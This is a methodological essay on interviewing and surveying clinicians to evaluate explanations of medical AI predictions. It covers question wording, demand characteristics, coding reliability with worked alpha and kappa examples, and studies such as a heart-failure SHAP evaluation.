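In a structured interview, every expert answers the same questions in the same order. This makes the answers comparable and lets the researcher count objections, but an expert who has misread the chart may answer every question without anyone noticing. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer works from a list of topics and is free to follow up. She can ask what the expert thinks a bar on the chart means, or why he frowned. But she may follow up unevenly, for instance by asking for reasons when an expert criticises the explanation but not when he praises it.

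In a think-aloud session, the expert says whatever comes to mind while doing a task, and the interviewer says almost nothing. *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) used this format with ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid as they looked at a prototype that predicts whether lung cancer will return. The researchers argue that conventional interviews are prone to distortion when oncologists, engineers and social scientists understand the terms in the questions differently.

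The session began with practice, because people tend to justify their thoughts when asked to report them. In one exercise, the oncologists talked through their choice of shoes that morning. The researchers asked for statements like "It is raining outside, so I should not wear white shoes" rather than an analysis of the thought, such as saying that one had chosen brown shoes because rain would not mark them. The oncologists then saw the risk score alone, and after that the score with an explanation that showed a few similar patients from the training data. Each time, the interviewer asked only, "Can you tell me what you are thinking?"

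Seven of the ten said the explanation confused or misled them. One asked whether the model had compared the patient with only the two others on the screen or with a larger group. The model had learned from more than 1,000 patients, but the explanation made it look as if it had compared this patient with only two. With only a rating of "somewhat unclear", the developers would have known that something was wrong but not what to fix.

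Anjara and colleagues conclude that thinking aloud produced more useful information than several months of meetings about what clinicians wanted. This is weak evidence that thinking aloud is better than an interview. The meetings involved only two oncologists and took place early in the project, to draw up a list of features. Much of the difference may come from giving people something concrete to react to, which any format can do.

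Bergomi and colleagues used the think-aloud method to measure how long clinicians spent on each type of explanation. Two of their ten participants, one from emergency medicine and one from infectious diseases, thought aloud in Italian, their native language, while they completed the questionnaire. The researcher spoke only if they fell silent for about ten seconds. The team calculated from timestamps in the transcripts that both clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart. They spent 20 to 30 seconds on the Bayesian network and more than 30 on AraucanaXAI, which draws a small decision tree for the patient in question.

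A clinician can finish quickly because a chart is clear, because she is skimming it or because she has given up, so the short times for SHAP do not necessarily show that it is easy to use, as the team suggests. These two clinicians often skipped the Bayesian network because they could not follow it. Talking also made the timings less accurate, because comments on one explanation ran into the next, and the researchers suggest timing a separate group who work in silence. Each clinician agreed with the model in nine out of ten cases, though five of the ten predictions were wrong, so thinking aloud did not make them more critical.

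Thinking aloud can provide evidence of whether an expert used the AI at all. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, the transcripts of seven participants, who made 21 decisions with the AI, contain no sign that it influenced them. Others discussed the recommendation but tended to criticise it without changing their own assessment. Sometimes their confidence changed but their decision did not, which is a good reason to ask for a confidence rating with every judgement.

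The formats work well together. An expert can think aloud as the prediction and then the explanation appear, answer the same few questions after each, and discuss the case freely at the end. But people can voice only the thoughts they are holding in mind, and a difficult case may leave them no attention to spare for talking. Anjara and colleagues point out that most of their oncologists were working in English, which was not their main language. Researchers should let experts think aloud in the language they usually use to discuss patients.

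### Wording the questions

Even a short question can suggest an answer. The leading versions below come from published studies, the first two from Bergomi and colleagues and the third from Liedeker and colleagues.

| Leading version | Neutral version |
|---|---|
| "Overall, do you agree with the predicted class for the patient?" | Before the prediction appears: "Would you admit this patient or send them home?" |
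| "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand." | Before and after the explanation: "What would you do for this patient now?" |
| "The explanation is complete and contains the most important features to justify the diagnosis." | "What, if anything, would you add to this explanation or take out of it?" |

The original version of the first question lets a clinician agree without having an opinion of her own. The second is a favourable statement for her to accept or reject, and people have some tendency to accept statements they read. The third has the same fault and also combines two questions, because an explanation can contain the most important features and still leave out something that matters. Experts can still be critical when answering such items, and Liedeker's physicians gave two of the three explanations rather low scores for completeness. But a researcher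 who gets high scores cannot tell how much of the approval came from the wording.

If a study needs fixed answers, each question should offer both sides. Anjara and colleagues asked ten oncologists whether the system was confusing or not confusing, and whether it was not useful or useful. Only four chose "useful".

The interviewer should also ask every expert, "What is the strongest reason to think that this explanation is wrong?" This makes objecting part of the task, so a polite cardiologist can criticise the chart without seeming rude. The question should come after the neutral ones because it is also a leading question, though it pushes experts towards criticism rather than agreement.

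Almost anyone can think of an objection when asked, so the number of objections means little compared with their content. An objection such as "The model may not have enough data" would apply to any explanation. A more useful one is "It gives the kidneys as a reason, but her creatinine has been at this level for six years", because it is about this patient and the researcher can check it against her record. If experts make specific, correct objections more often when the prediction is wrong, the explanations are helping them find errors.

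### Demand characteristics

Experts may guess what the interviewer hopes to hear even when no question suggests it. The cues that reveal this, such as the interviewer's manner, the setting or the procedure itself, are called demand characteristics. In a study of explanations, the most obvious cue is that the interviewer built the explanation method.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of this cue in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human-computer interaction). They held short interviews with 450 men in Bangalore: 200 students at an elite scientific institute and 250 auto-rickshaw drivers. Each man watched a music video on two identical phones and said which version looked better, or whether they looked the same. In the first experiment, with 200 of the men, the two videos were identical, but the interviewer said that one phone was using her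 new video player.

Of the 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other one, and only 56 correctly said the two looked the same. Dell and colleagues divide the first number by the second to get a ratio of about 2.5. The ratio varied with the interviewer and the participants. When a foreign researcher interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator, 35 drivers preferred her video and 7 preferred the other, a ratio of 5. When a local researcher interviewed students, 24 preferred the interviewer's video and 14 preferred the other, a ratio of 1.7, and chance could explain a gap of that size.

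The fivefold figure is uncertain because each group had only 50 men and the differences between groups in this experiment were not statistically significant. The foreign interviewer also differed from the local one in two ways, her status and her need for a translator, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

A second experiment gave clearer evidence. The researchers made one video obviously worse by lowering its resolution and halving its frame rate. When nobody claimed either video, 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer said the bad one was hers, 27 of 50 did. Among the students, who had experience with sophisticated technology, the number rose from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50.

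One student, who had watched the same video twice, praised the interviewer's player for a better frame rate that reduced blur. Dell and colleagues think the participants had come to believe that the interviewer's video was better, and were not merely being polite. If so, telling experts that honest opinions are welcome can't protect a study, and neither can getting a detailed technical justification from them. A cardiologist may sincerely explain at length why a chart makes clinical sense, even though she would have said the same about a worse one.

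The figures of 2.5 and 5 may not hold for senior specialists. Dell and colleagues tested only interviewers whose status was equal to or higher than the participants', and the bias was smallest where the social gap was smallest. A consultant cardiologist usually outranks the doctoral student who interviews her, and she is used to contradicting junior colleagues. Some participants even try to prove the researcher wrong, and a cardiologist who resents the arrival of AI might do the same.

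Specialists are probably somewhat biased too. The students knew about technology, yet when the foreign researcher interviewed them, 25 preferred her video and 11 preferred the other. A cardiologist is an expert on the patient but a novice on explanation methods, so she may defer to the interviewer about the chart even while disagreeing with him about the treatment. She may also work with the team. In the Madrid study, the oncologists worked at the hospital leading the project's clinical side, and a computer scientist from the project invited them but did not attend the sessions. Experts are likely to be somewhat polite towards colleagues, and this will probably affect their opinions of the explanation more than their decisions about the patient.

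The remedies take little effort. Someone who did not build the method should run the session and should not reveal whose method it is. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to ask for facts where they can and to use opinions as a supplement. In these interviews, the facts are decisions, estimates and errors found in the record.

A team can measure experts' bias towards its new work. The interviewer shows each expert two charts from the same method that differ only in colour, and describes one, chosen at random, as the team's new version. If most of the experts find the "new" chart more convincing, readers should discount the praise in the rest of the study. This test has to come at the end of the session because it tells experts which chart is supposedly new, a cue the rest of the session avoids. The team also needs ethical approval for the deception and must explain it to the experts afterwards.

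### Introductions that prime

An interviewer's introduction can suggest to experts what to look for before they see the first case. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025) interviewed four radiologists and two neurologists about explanations for a model that detects dementia in brain scans. The interviewers opened by describing the goals of explainable AI, including causality, confidence, informativeness and trustworthiness. They then presented the explanations one at a time and asked about the usability of each.

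The experts did criticise what they saw. Radiologists found the heatmaps of limited use, and neurologists feared that charts of how similar patients had declined would alarm their own patients. But an expert who has just heard that explanations exist to provide confidence and trustworthiness will probably judge how well each one does that, and is less likely to ask whether it is true or whether she needs an explanation at all.

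The opening also makes some of the answers ambiguous. The experts wanted the system to state how certain it was, and the word "confidence" in the introduction may have prompted this. It probably didn't, because the physicians in Liedeker's study also wanted to know how uncertain the predictions were, and the report of that study describes no such introduction. Singh and colleagues also interviewed some of the experts in pairs. The first expert to answer primes the second unless both write down their views before either speaks.

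An introduction should teach experts how to read an explanation without telling them what it is good for. Anjara and colleagues showed oncologists a one-minute video that covered the system's goals but not how it worked, and most of them then found the explanation confusing. For the heart-failure model, the interviewer might say: "Each bar shows how far one piece of information moved the model's estimate for this patient. It does not show what is making her ill. Some of the predictions you will see are wrong, and some of the explanations may be wrong too."

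The warning is worth including but will not be enough. Bergomi's clinicians knew that the model had misclassified some of their patients, and they still agreed with it 86% of the time. The order of the cases may have contributed. The researchers showed five correct predictions before five wrong ones, to avoid turning the clinicians against the explanations. By the sixth patient, the clinicians therefore had some reason to trust the model. A random order would have avoided this.

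Showing experts earlier results can also prime them. Liedeker and colleagues began their follow-up interviews by presenting the questionnaire findings, then asked the physicians why they had found the explanations fairly plausible but would not use similar ones with a colleague. The physicians replied that they had no information about how reliable the explanations were. That reason is sensible, but they gave it after the researchers had pointed out a discrepancy for them to explain. Asking "When would you use an explanation like this, and when would you not?" before presenting any results would have given the physicians less to rationalise.

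### What experts can report about their own reasoning

Even an expert who feels free to disagree may not know why she does. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgements. They argued that people explain a judgement by applying a general theory about what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering the mental process. These explanations are correct when the real influence was noticeable and seems a likely cause, and wrong otherwise.

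The cardiologist who raised her estimate from 15% to 30% might therefore say that the creatinine persuaded her, because it is a respectable reason to worry about a patient with heart failure. She would be unlikely to mention a red bar at the top of the chart, even if that was what changed her mind.

In one experiment from the review, Bem and McConnell (1970) led people to write essays against their own opinions under conditions that usually change the writer's mind. The participants' opinions did change, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. A cardiologist who tries to recall her original view after seeing the explanation could honestly make the same mistake, so the interviewer needs her first judgement in writing before she sees the explanation.

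Psychologists dispute how far this scepticism should go. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argues that their data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics. Anjara and colleagues adopt another defence from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, that thinking aloud during a task mostly just slows the thinking down. Reporting "her creatinine is high" while reading the record is different from explaining afterwards why one decided to treat her.

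The things an expert mentions as she works through a case are reasonably good evidence of what she was attending to, though never a complete record. Her account of what caused her decision is a hypothesis, which the researcher can often test. If she says she based the decision on creatinine, the researcher can later show her a similar patient with normal creatinine and see whether her decision changes.

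Some expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts can use it but cannot put it into words. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, looked for signs of this in nine experts who had scored business proposals based on patents. They adjusted a small language model to reproduce each expert's scores, first using a description of the expert's professional background, then adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. With the criteria added, the model matched the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points, and more often for only one. When they also added the expert's reasoning about example proposals, the model again matched seven of the nine less often than with the background alone.

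The result fits the idea that stated criteria leave out much of an expert's judgement, but it has other possible explanations. A more capable model, or another method of adjusting it, might have used the criteria better. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalisations. And judging whether a business idea is innovative is a less clearly defined task than reading a blood test. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a longer verbal account is more accurate. An interviewer who keeps asking "why?" may be collecting the expert's theories about their own judgement.

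The experts were also inconsistent. When they scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the exact rate is uncertain. Researchers who collect ratings can check for this by repeating a case or two some weeks later. If an expert's rating of the same explanation moves by a point, a half-point difference between two explanation methods is weak evidence that one is better.

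Interviewers can draw out some tacit knowledge by asking about concrete situations. Cognitive task analysis is a family of techniques for studying how skilled people do their work. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists several, including observation, thinking aloud, interviews that use probe questions to prompt recall, and reviews of critical incidents. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, a study of anaesthesia, researchers charted who does what and when during a complex but ordinary situation, then asked experts to reflect on the charts.

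In the heart-failure interview, the interviewer can similarly ask the cardiologist what she would look at next, what result would change her mind and what a junior doctor might miss in this patient. She may still be unable to justify some of her reactions. If she says that the chart "just looks wrong for her", the interviewer should record this as an objection and ask which part looks wrong. Interviewers usually accept praise without asking for reasons, but if they require reasons for objections, they will lose the ones that come from tacit knowledge.

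## Analysing the answers, with a heart-failure study as the example

Researchers can introduce as much bias when analysing interviews as an interviewer can with a leading question. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the heart-failure study by Sophie Haas, Malte Högemann and Oliver Thomas, documents its analysis in enough detail for a reader to check it.

The team interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All fifteen saw the same patient and the same prediction, which a model had calculated from seven blood values. They also saw three explanations of the prediction. The SHAP explanation was a bar chart. The counterfactuals were a table of three altered sets of blood values, with the risk the model would have given for each. The third, called an Anchor, was the rule that if two of the blood values pass certain thresholds, the model puts the risk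 between 67% and 100%.

The questions came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire on which people normally rate favourable statements about an explanation. Haas and colleagues turned it into open questions on seven topics: comprehension, level of detail, completeness, actionability, usefulness, accuracy and trust. They rotated which explanation came first and finally asked each participant to rank the three. With open questions, the researcher has to judge afterwards from a cardiologist's answers whether she was satisfied, whereas on a rating scale she would record this herself.

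The sessions lasted 27 to 43 minutes and covered seven questions on each of three explanations. That left about two minutes per answer at most, and many of the answers were probably short as a result.

### Turning transcripts into codes

Coding means labelling passages of a transcript so that researchers can compare what interviewees said about the same topic. Suppose a cardiologist says of the 74-year-old's chart, "Good that it includes her creatinine, but eight what?" A coder might label the first half as praise for completeness and the second as a sign of confusion about the units.

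Haas and colleagues coded the answers in two steps. They first used a fixed code for each of the seven topics and marked opinions as positive or negative. They then went through the material again to find topics that the questionnaire had not covered. These emerging codes included whether the explanation agreed with the participant's view of the patient, how quickly the participant could read it and whether they had misunderstood it.

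Fixed codes make the three explanations comparable because every participant answered the same questions about each. Emerging codes capture what the questions missed, but their counts are harder to interpret. For example, ten participants said, without being asked directly, that SHAP matched their clinical reasoning. The other five may have agreed, disagreed or never thought about it.

Coders also have to know which explanation a remark refers to. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants used the names of two kinds of explanation interchangeably in their written comments and gave both kinds similar usefulness ratings, so no coder could reliably separate the comments. The heart-failure team largely avoided this problem by using three explanations that looked quite different and asking all the questions about one before showing the next.

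### Counting people and counting mentions

Haas and colleagues report how many passages received each code and how many people those passages came from. The table gives the number of people first, with the number of passages in brackets.

| Code | SHAP: positive | SHAP: negative | Counterfactuals: positive | Counterfactuals: negative | Anchors: positive | Anchors: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
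| Comprehension | 14 (18) | 1 (1) | 12 (16) | 2 (2) | 10 (12) | 4 (5) |
| Completeness | 10 (12) | 5 (8) | 8 (10) | 5 (7) | 5 (5) | 10 (11) |
| Usefulness | 10 (13) | 4 (4) | 10 (12) | 5 (9) | 11 (11) | 2 (2) |
| Accuracy | 9 (12) | 5 (5) | 8 (9) | 7 (7) | 4 (4) | 8 (8) |
| Trust | 11 (12) | 4 (4) | 12 (13) | 3 (3) | 7 (8) | 6 (6) |
| Agreement with own reasoning | 10 (13) | – | 8 (11) | – | 4 (4) | – |
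| Meaning unclear | – | 7 (11) | – | 6 (8) | – | 4 (4) |

Counting remarks instead of people can reverse a finding. Participants criticised the usefulness of counterfactuals nine times and what the counterfactuals told them about accuracy seven times, which makes usefulness look like the bigger complaint. But five people made the nine remarks about usefulness, while seven people made the seven about accuracy. One talkative cardiologist can make a complaint look common, so a claim about how many experts hold a view should be based on the number of people who expressed it.

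Even a team that records both the number of mentions and the number of respondents can confuse them. The article's text reports that eleven respondents had negative perceptions of the Anchor's completeness, but its table shows eleven mentions from ten respondents.

The counts may also hide mixed opinions. For each explanation and each of the seven topics, the numbers of people who commented positively and negatively add up to fifteen at most. In half an hour, at least a few clinicians would probably praise a chart for including the main blood values and then complain that it left out the normal ranges. Haas and colleagues explain that they left some ambivalent statements out of both columns. A third column for mixed views would have kept these statements, which could be very useful to designers.

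### Checking whether two coders agree

If two people would code the same transcript differently, the counts depend on who coded it. Researchers check this by having two coders label the same material independently. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor measure, because coders who use one label most of the time will often agree by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

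α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the coders actually showed and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had assigned the labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two coders label 20 passages as positive or negative. They agree on 11 positives and 7 negatives and disagree on the remaining 2, where each of them chooses "positive" once. The observed disagreement is 2/20, or 0.10. To find the expected disagreement, put all 40 labels (24 positive and 16 negative) into a hat and draw two. The chance that they differ is

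Dₑ = (2 × 24 × 16) / (40 × 39) = 0.49

so α = 1 − 0.10/0.49 = 0.80. The correction can be severe. In one of Krippendorff's own examples, two observers agree on six items out of ten, and alpha is only 0.095. The same formula extends to more than two coders, to missing labels and to ordered ratings, for which a large disagreement counts more than a small one.

*K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the usual thresholds. An alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.67 to 0.79 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Haas and colleagues double-coded eight of their fifteen interviews and obtained an alpha of 0.815. They then discussed their differences, settled the codebook and divided the other seven interviews between them.

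That result is respectable but only just above the threshold, and it has no confidence interval. Researchers can calculate one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly sampling the coded passages with replacement and computing alpha for each sample. With material from eight interviews, the interval might well extend below 0.80. Coding may be more reliable for the seven interviews that had one coder each, because the codebook was final by then, or less reliable, because nobody was checking. Double-coding two of these interviews would have helped to show which was the case.

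A single alpha can also hide one unreliable code among many reliable ones. *Assessing Questionable and Responsible Research Practices in Psychology Master's Theses* reports alpha for each item. Nearly all the values were 0.84 or higher, but the value for whether a thesis reported an effect size was 0.66. The coders had disagreed about whether a correlation counted as an effect size. In the heart-failure study, "comprehension" is probably easier to code consistently than "agreement with own reasoning", and a reader would want to know how reliable each was.

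Alpha also does not show why coders differ. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects. It falls when one coder is consistently more generous than the other, much as it would if both were careless, but stays high when both are equally generous, so their shared bias goes unnoticed. The two interviewers in the heart-failure study apparently also did the coding, and one of them had helped to develop the prototype. A third coder with no stake in the prototype would have been a better check on shared optimism than a higher alpha.

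### Looking for the people who disagree

After finding a pattern, the researcher should search the transcripts for answers that contradict it. The obvious pattern in this study is that clinicians like SHAP, which twelve of the fifteen ranked first. The published average rank implies that two of the others ranked it second and one ranked it last. A designer would learn more from a paragraph on that last person's reasons than from another quotation from the twelve.

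Objections are easy to miss when a code counts only agreement. The table in the article records six people who thought the counterfactuals could help them choose a treatment, but it has no negative count for that code. The text quotes several participants who objected to this use. One cardiologist warned that the counterfactuals might prompt someone to give a transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, "which wouldn't be the right step". Another participant pointed out that doctors cannot influence NT-proBNP directly. The coders may have counted these objections under usefulness or actionability, but a reader who looks only at the table would conclude that nobody had objected.

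"Agreement with own reasoning" also has no negative count for any of the three explanations. Perhaps nobody disagreed, but the team created this code because participants kept expressing agreement, which makes disagreement easy to miss. Researchers can correct for this by defining an opposite for every emerging code and then rereading all the transcripts for that opposite, preferably with a second person doing the reading.

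Comparing the codes also shows that the clinicians reacted inconsistently to explanations that told them what they already knew. One cardiologist approved of SHAP because it put NT-proBNP first, as he or she would have guessed. Ten participants criticised the Anchor as too simple or of little added value, and the internist complained, "I already knew that." The counts alone do not show this inconsistency because the two reactions fall under different codes, "agreement" and "relevance".

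### What the answers support

The preference for SHAP is the study's firmest result. If the participants had chosen at random, the chance that twelve or more would pick SHAP would be about 3 in 10,000. Haas and colleagues note that the clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed also favoured it. Demand characteristics probably matter less here than elsewhere in the study, because all three explanations belonged to the same prototype and a polite participant had no obvious reason to favour one.

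The participants' preferences are less clear, because SHAP was the only one of the three methods drawn as a chart, and ten people praised its bars and colours. "In everyday practice, visualization beats text," one cardiologist said. The team could have separated the effect of the format from that of the method by showing some participants the SHAP values as a table and the counterfactuals as a chart.

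The evidence on understanding is weaker. Fourteen of the fifteen participants said that SHAP improved their comprehension of the prediction, and seven showed confusion about what it meant, so at least six did both. Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation resolved the confusion over labels and units, which means these six may have understood the chart in the end. But the interviewers introduced each explanation before asking about it, and they did not use comprehension questions to test participants' understanding.

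Six people initially read the three rows of the counterfactual table as a series over time. A cardiologist who makes this mistake might think the model is forecasting her patient's recovery.

Coding can count a participant's misunderstanding in an explanation's favour, as the answers about accuracy show. The interviewers asked what information each explanation gave about the reliability or accuracy of the prediction, and the coders recorded nine participants as positive about SHAP and five as negative. The negative participants were closer to the truth, because SHAP values do not measure accuracy. The 74-year-old's bars would be the same whether or not she went on to deteriorate.

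Those nine clinicians may have meant something sensible, for example that a strange chart would make them doubt the prediction. That would be a useful warning if strange charts appeared more often with wrong predictions, but one patient's case isn't enough to establish that. Because the question was factual, "positive" and "negative" were poor labels for the answers. The coders could have avoided the problem by recording what each participant believed the chart indicated about accuracy, and then whether that belief was correct.

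Ten of the fifteen clinicians found that SHAP matched their reasoning, but the explanations they saw had already been checked for clinical plausibility. Two cardiologists involved in the project, with 42 and 44 years of experience, had reviewed the patient's case and the explanations before the interviews. Neither had worked on the model. The check was a reasonable way to avoid wasting the clinicians' time on implausible explanations, but it also left them little reason to disagree. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence about the charts that the prototype would produce for other patients, particularly those for whom its prediction is wrong.

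Haas and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that they used a convenience sample, that the order of presentation may still have had some effect, and that showing only one example of each method was a weakness. They state that the model, built from 173 observations, is not fit for clinical use. They ask for later studies to include unusual cases and to measure decisions, time and the ability to detect the model's errors. Their claim of saturation, that no substantively new codes appeared after the thirteenth interview, applies to opinions about this one patient.

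The researchers mainly recommend showing SHAP by default and letting clinicians open the other explanations when they need more detail. Eight participants asked for a combination like this, so it is worth prototyping. However, none of them had used one, and the researchers say that several explanations could contradict each other or overload clinicians.

### When experts agree with one another

Researchers also use agreement statistics between the experts to show that they judged the explanations alike. Suppose two cardiologists each review 100 explanations and each approve 90.

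| | Second cardiologist approves | Second cardiologist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cardiologist approves | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First cardiologist rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84% of the explanations, which sounds like a shared standard. But two people who each approved 90% at random would both approve 81 and both reject 1, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

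κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Krippendorff's alpha for the same table is 0.12. If each cardiologist had approved 50 explanations, and both had approved the same 42 and rejected the same 42, they would still have agreed on 84%, but kappa would be 0.68.

The difference comes from the rejections. Of the ten explanations that the first cardiologist rejected, the second rejected only two. The cardiologists agreed that most explanations were acceptable but hardly agreed on which were bad, and a validation study needs to identify the bad ones. A low kappa does not prove that their approval was careless, because if nearly all the explanations were good, they had few chances to agree on a bad one. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table and include enough faulty or sham explanations to give experts something to reject.

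A high kappa can also mislead. *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment* reports a kappa of 0.85 between a model's heatmaps and the consensus of radiologists, and treats this as a measure of how well the explanations perform, but it measures their plausibility rather than their faithfulness to the model.

Experts who agree that an area matters may also disagree about what it contains. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described the areas that a lung-cancer model had picked out on scans, and they agreed on the main radiological label for only 12% of them. Two radiologists who approve of the same heatmap could therefore have different diagnoses in mind.

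Written comments can show such differences when scores do not. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise a rare group of inherited muscle diseases on MRI scans, with an accuracy of about 95%. Seven radiologists marked the important areas on five scans, and the researchers calculated what share of each saliency map's weight fell inside the marks. For one scan, the share was 80% using a senior radiologist's marks, but it ranged from 0% to 84% across the seven radiologists, although the map was the same.

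The radiologists then commented on the maps in an online survey. Some found them too generic because they highlighted large areas outside the muscles of interest, while others called them incomplete. Both complaints lead to low ratings, but they call for opposite fixes. The paper first says that the radiologists were split on this point and later that they "uniformly" described the maps as broad and generic. Counting how many radiologists made each complaint would have prevented this contradiction.

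Five of the seven said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Their disapproval could not show whether the maps were unfaithful, but a computational test suggested that they were. When the researchers blurred the most highlighted parts of a scan, the model's output changed barely more than when they blurred the least highlighted parts. The maps may have missed what the model relied on, but a model that can find the same evidence in many parts of a scan would produce a similar result.

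Experts' favourites can also change from one case to the next. In *Assessing the Value of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Frasson, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) asked seven radiologists to choose the best of several explanations for each of several scans of the same disease. No more than three radiologists chose the same explanation for any scan, and for one scan all seven chose different ones. SHAP, the clear favourite in the heart-failure study, might remain so for a second and third patient, since a bar chart stays easy to read, but nobody has tested this with the same clinicians.

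### What a report should disclose

The most relevant checklist for reporting such work is CLIX-M, presented in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025). Its 14 items are based on a qualitative study and earlier literature. The first covers the purpose of the explanations. Three more cover clinical qualities: relevance to the task, coherence with medical knowledge, and actionability. The rest cover technical matters such as correctness, consistency, bias and the difference between explanations of right and wrong predictions.

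Experts rate the three clinical qualities on four-point scales, for example from "very incoherent" to "very coherent". There is no neutral option, so they have to give either a positive or a negative rating. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts. They also advise against relying on a total score, because a chart can be coherent without suggesting any action.

The checklist's best feature is that it separates coherence from correctness. In one of its examples, an expert considers the main factors clinically relevant, but the explanations match the known truth only 40% of the time. Reporting only the expert's opinion would hide this problem.

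CLIX-M favours explanations that agree with clinicians' reasoning, partly because such agreement increases trust, so an accurate explanation of a faulty model would score badly on coherence. None of its 14 items directly assesses whether an explanation reflects what the model did, and it gives no guidance on interviewing experts or coding their answers. Its developers call it provisional and plan to refine it through a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts answers repeated rounds of questions until it approaches consensus.

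Until a fuller standard exists, a report of an interview study should add these details:

| What to disclose | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| How the team chose the cases and explanations, and how many it rejected | Whether the experts could have met an implausible explanation |
| Who interviewed, who coded and who had helped to build the system | How far to discount the praise |
| The introduction and questions, word for word | Whether the wording invited approval |
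| The codebook, with an opposite for every code | Whether the coders could record dissent |
| The number of people for, against, mixed and silent on each code | Whether a view was common or came from one talkative person |
| Agreement between coders for each code, with a confidence interval | Which counts are unreliable |

Haas and colleagues already publish their interview guide, codebook and translated excerpts, but keep the full transcripts confidential. A team in that position can still publish every passage behind its most important claims, with identifying details removed. For the claims about what clinicians inferred about accuracy from SHAP, that would mean 17 passages, and readers could then judge how many of the nine favourable participants had misunderstood the chart.

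## Why specialists approve explanations that match what they know

Experts who comment on an explanation tend to compare it with what they already believe. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), specialists tried a prototype that gave reasons for its advice on staffing shifts. They particularly valued reasons that agreed with their own knowledge or extended it. They made 32 positive remarks about explanations and four negative ones. The negative remarks came from three people, who all complained of information overload, and nobody said that a reason was wrong.

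The reasons may all have been sound, or the specialists may have approved of anything that sounded familiar. To find out which, researchers have to control how good the explanations are.

### An experiment with X-rays and butterflies

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. Participants looked at four chest X-rays and decided whether each showed pneumonia in one lobe of a lung or a pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung). After each decision, they saw an explanation of a model's prediction and said whether they would recommend that model. The researchers scored the answers from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

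Each explanation combined a heatmap with a number. The heatmap was either aligned with medical knowledge, highlighting the part of the chest that a doctor would check, or unaligned, highlighting somewhere irrelevant. The number, called an F-score, represented the explanation's faithfulness to the model. To calculate an F-score, a researcher alters the image slightly in many ways and counts how often a simple model based on the explanation gives about the same output as the real model. In this study the F-score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Each X-ray had a different combination of heatmap and score, and the researchers told participants that each combination came from a different model with 97% accuracy.

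Han and colleagues used two butterfly tasks to test whether any effect came from knowing the subject or from being a doctor. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarchs from females. They taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and both then behaved like the experts in the other tasks. The table gives the average change in rating for the other two tasks.

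| Task and group | Aligned heatmap, when the F-score is high | Aligned heatmap, when the F-score is low | High F-score, when the heatmap is aligned | High F-score, when the heatmap is unaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors | +1.81 | +1.11 | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| X-rays, students | +0.23 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Butterfly sex, taught students | +1.50 | +1.05 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, untaught doctors | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80 |

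The largest effect among the doctors, 1.81 points, is not evidence of bias. When the F-score is high, the heatmap shows what the model relied on, and a doctor has good reason to reject a model that relies on the wrong part of the chest. But an explanation with an F-score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the model, so a careful doctor would give the same rating wherever the heatmap pointed. The doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher when such a heatmap pointed to the right place, more than the step from "neutral" to "mildly recommend".

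Students who had just learned to tell male monarch butterflies from females reacted in much the same way, while doctors without that lesson hardly reacted to alignment at all, so medical training does not seem to be the cause. People who have a standard to compare an explanation with apparently use it, even after being told that the explanation is unfaithful. The doctors may also have distrusted the F-score, which was new to them. One wrote that the heatmaps were "more important than any F value stats". Han and colleagues explained the score to participants but do not report testing whether they understood it.

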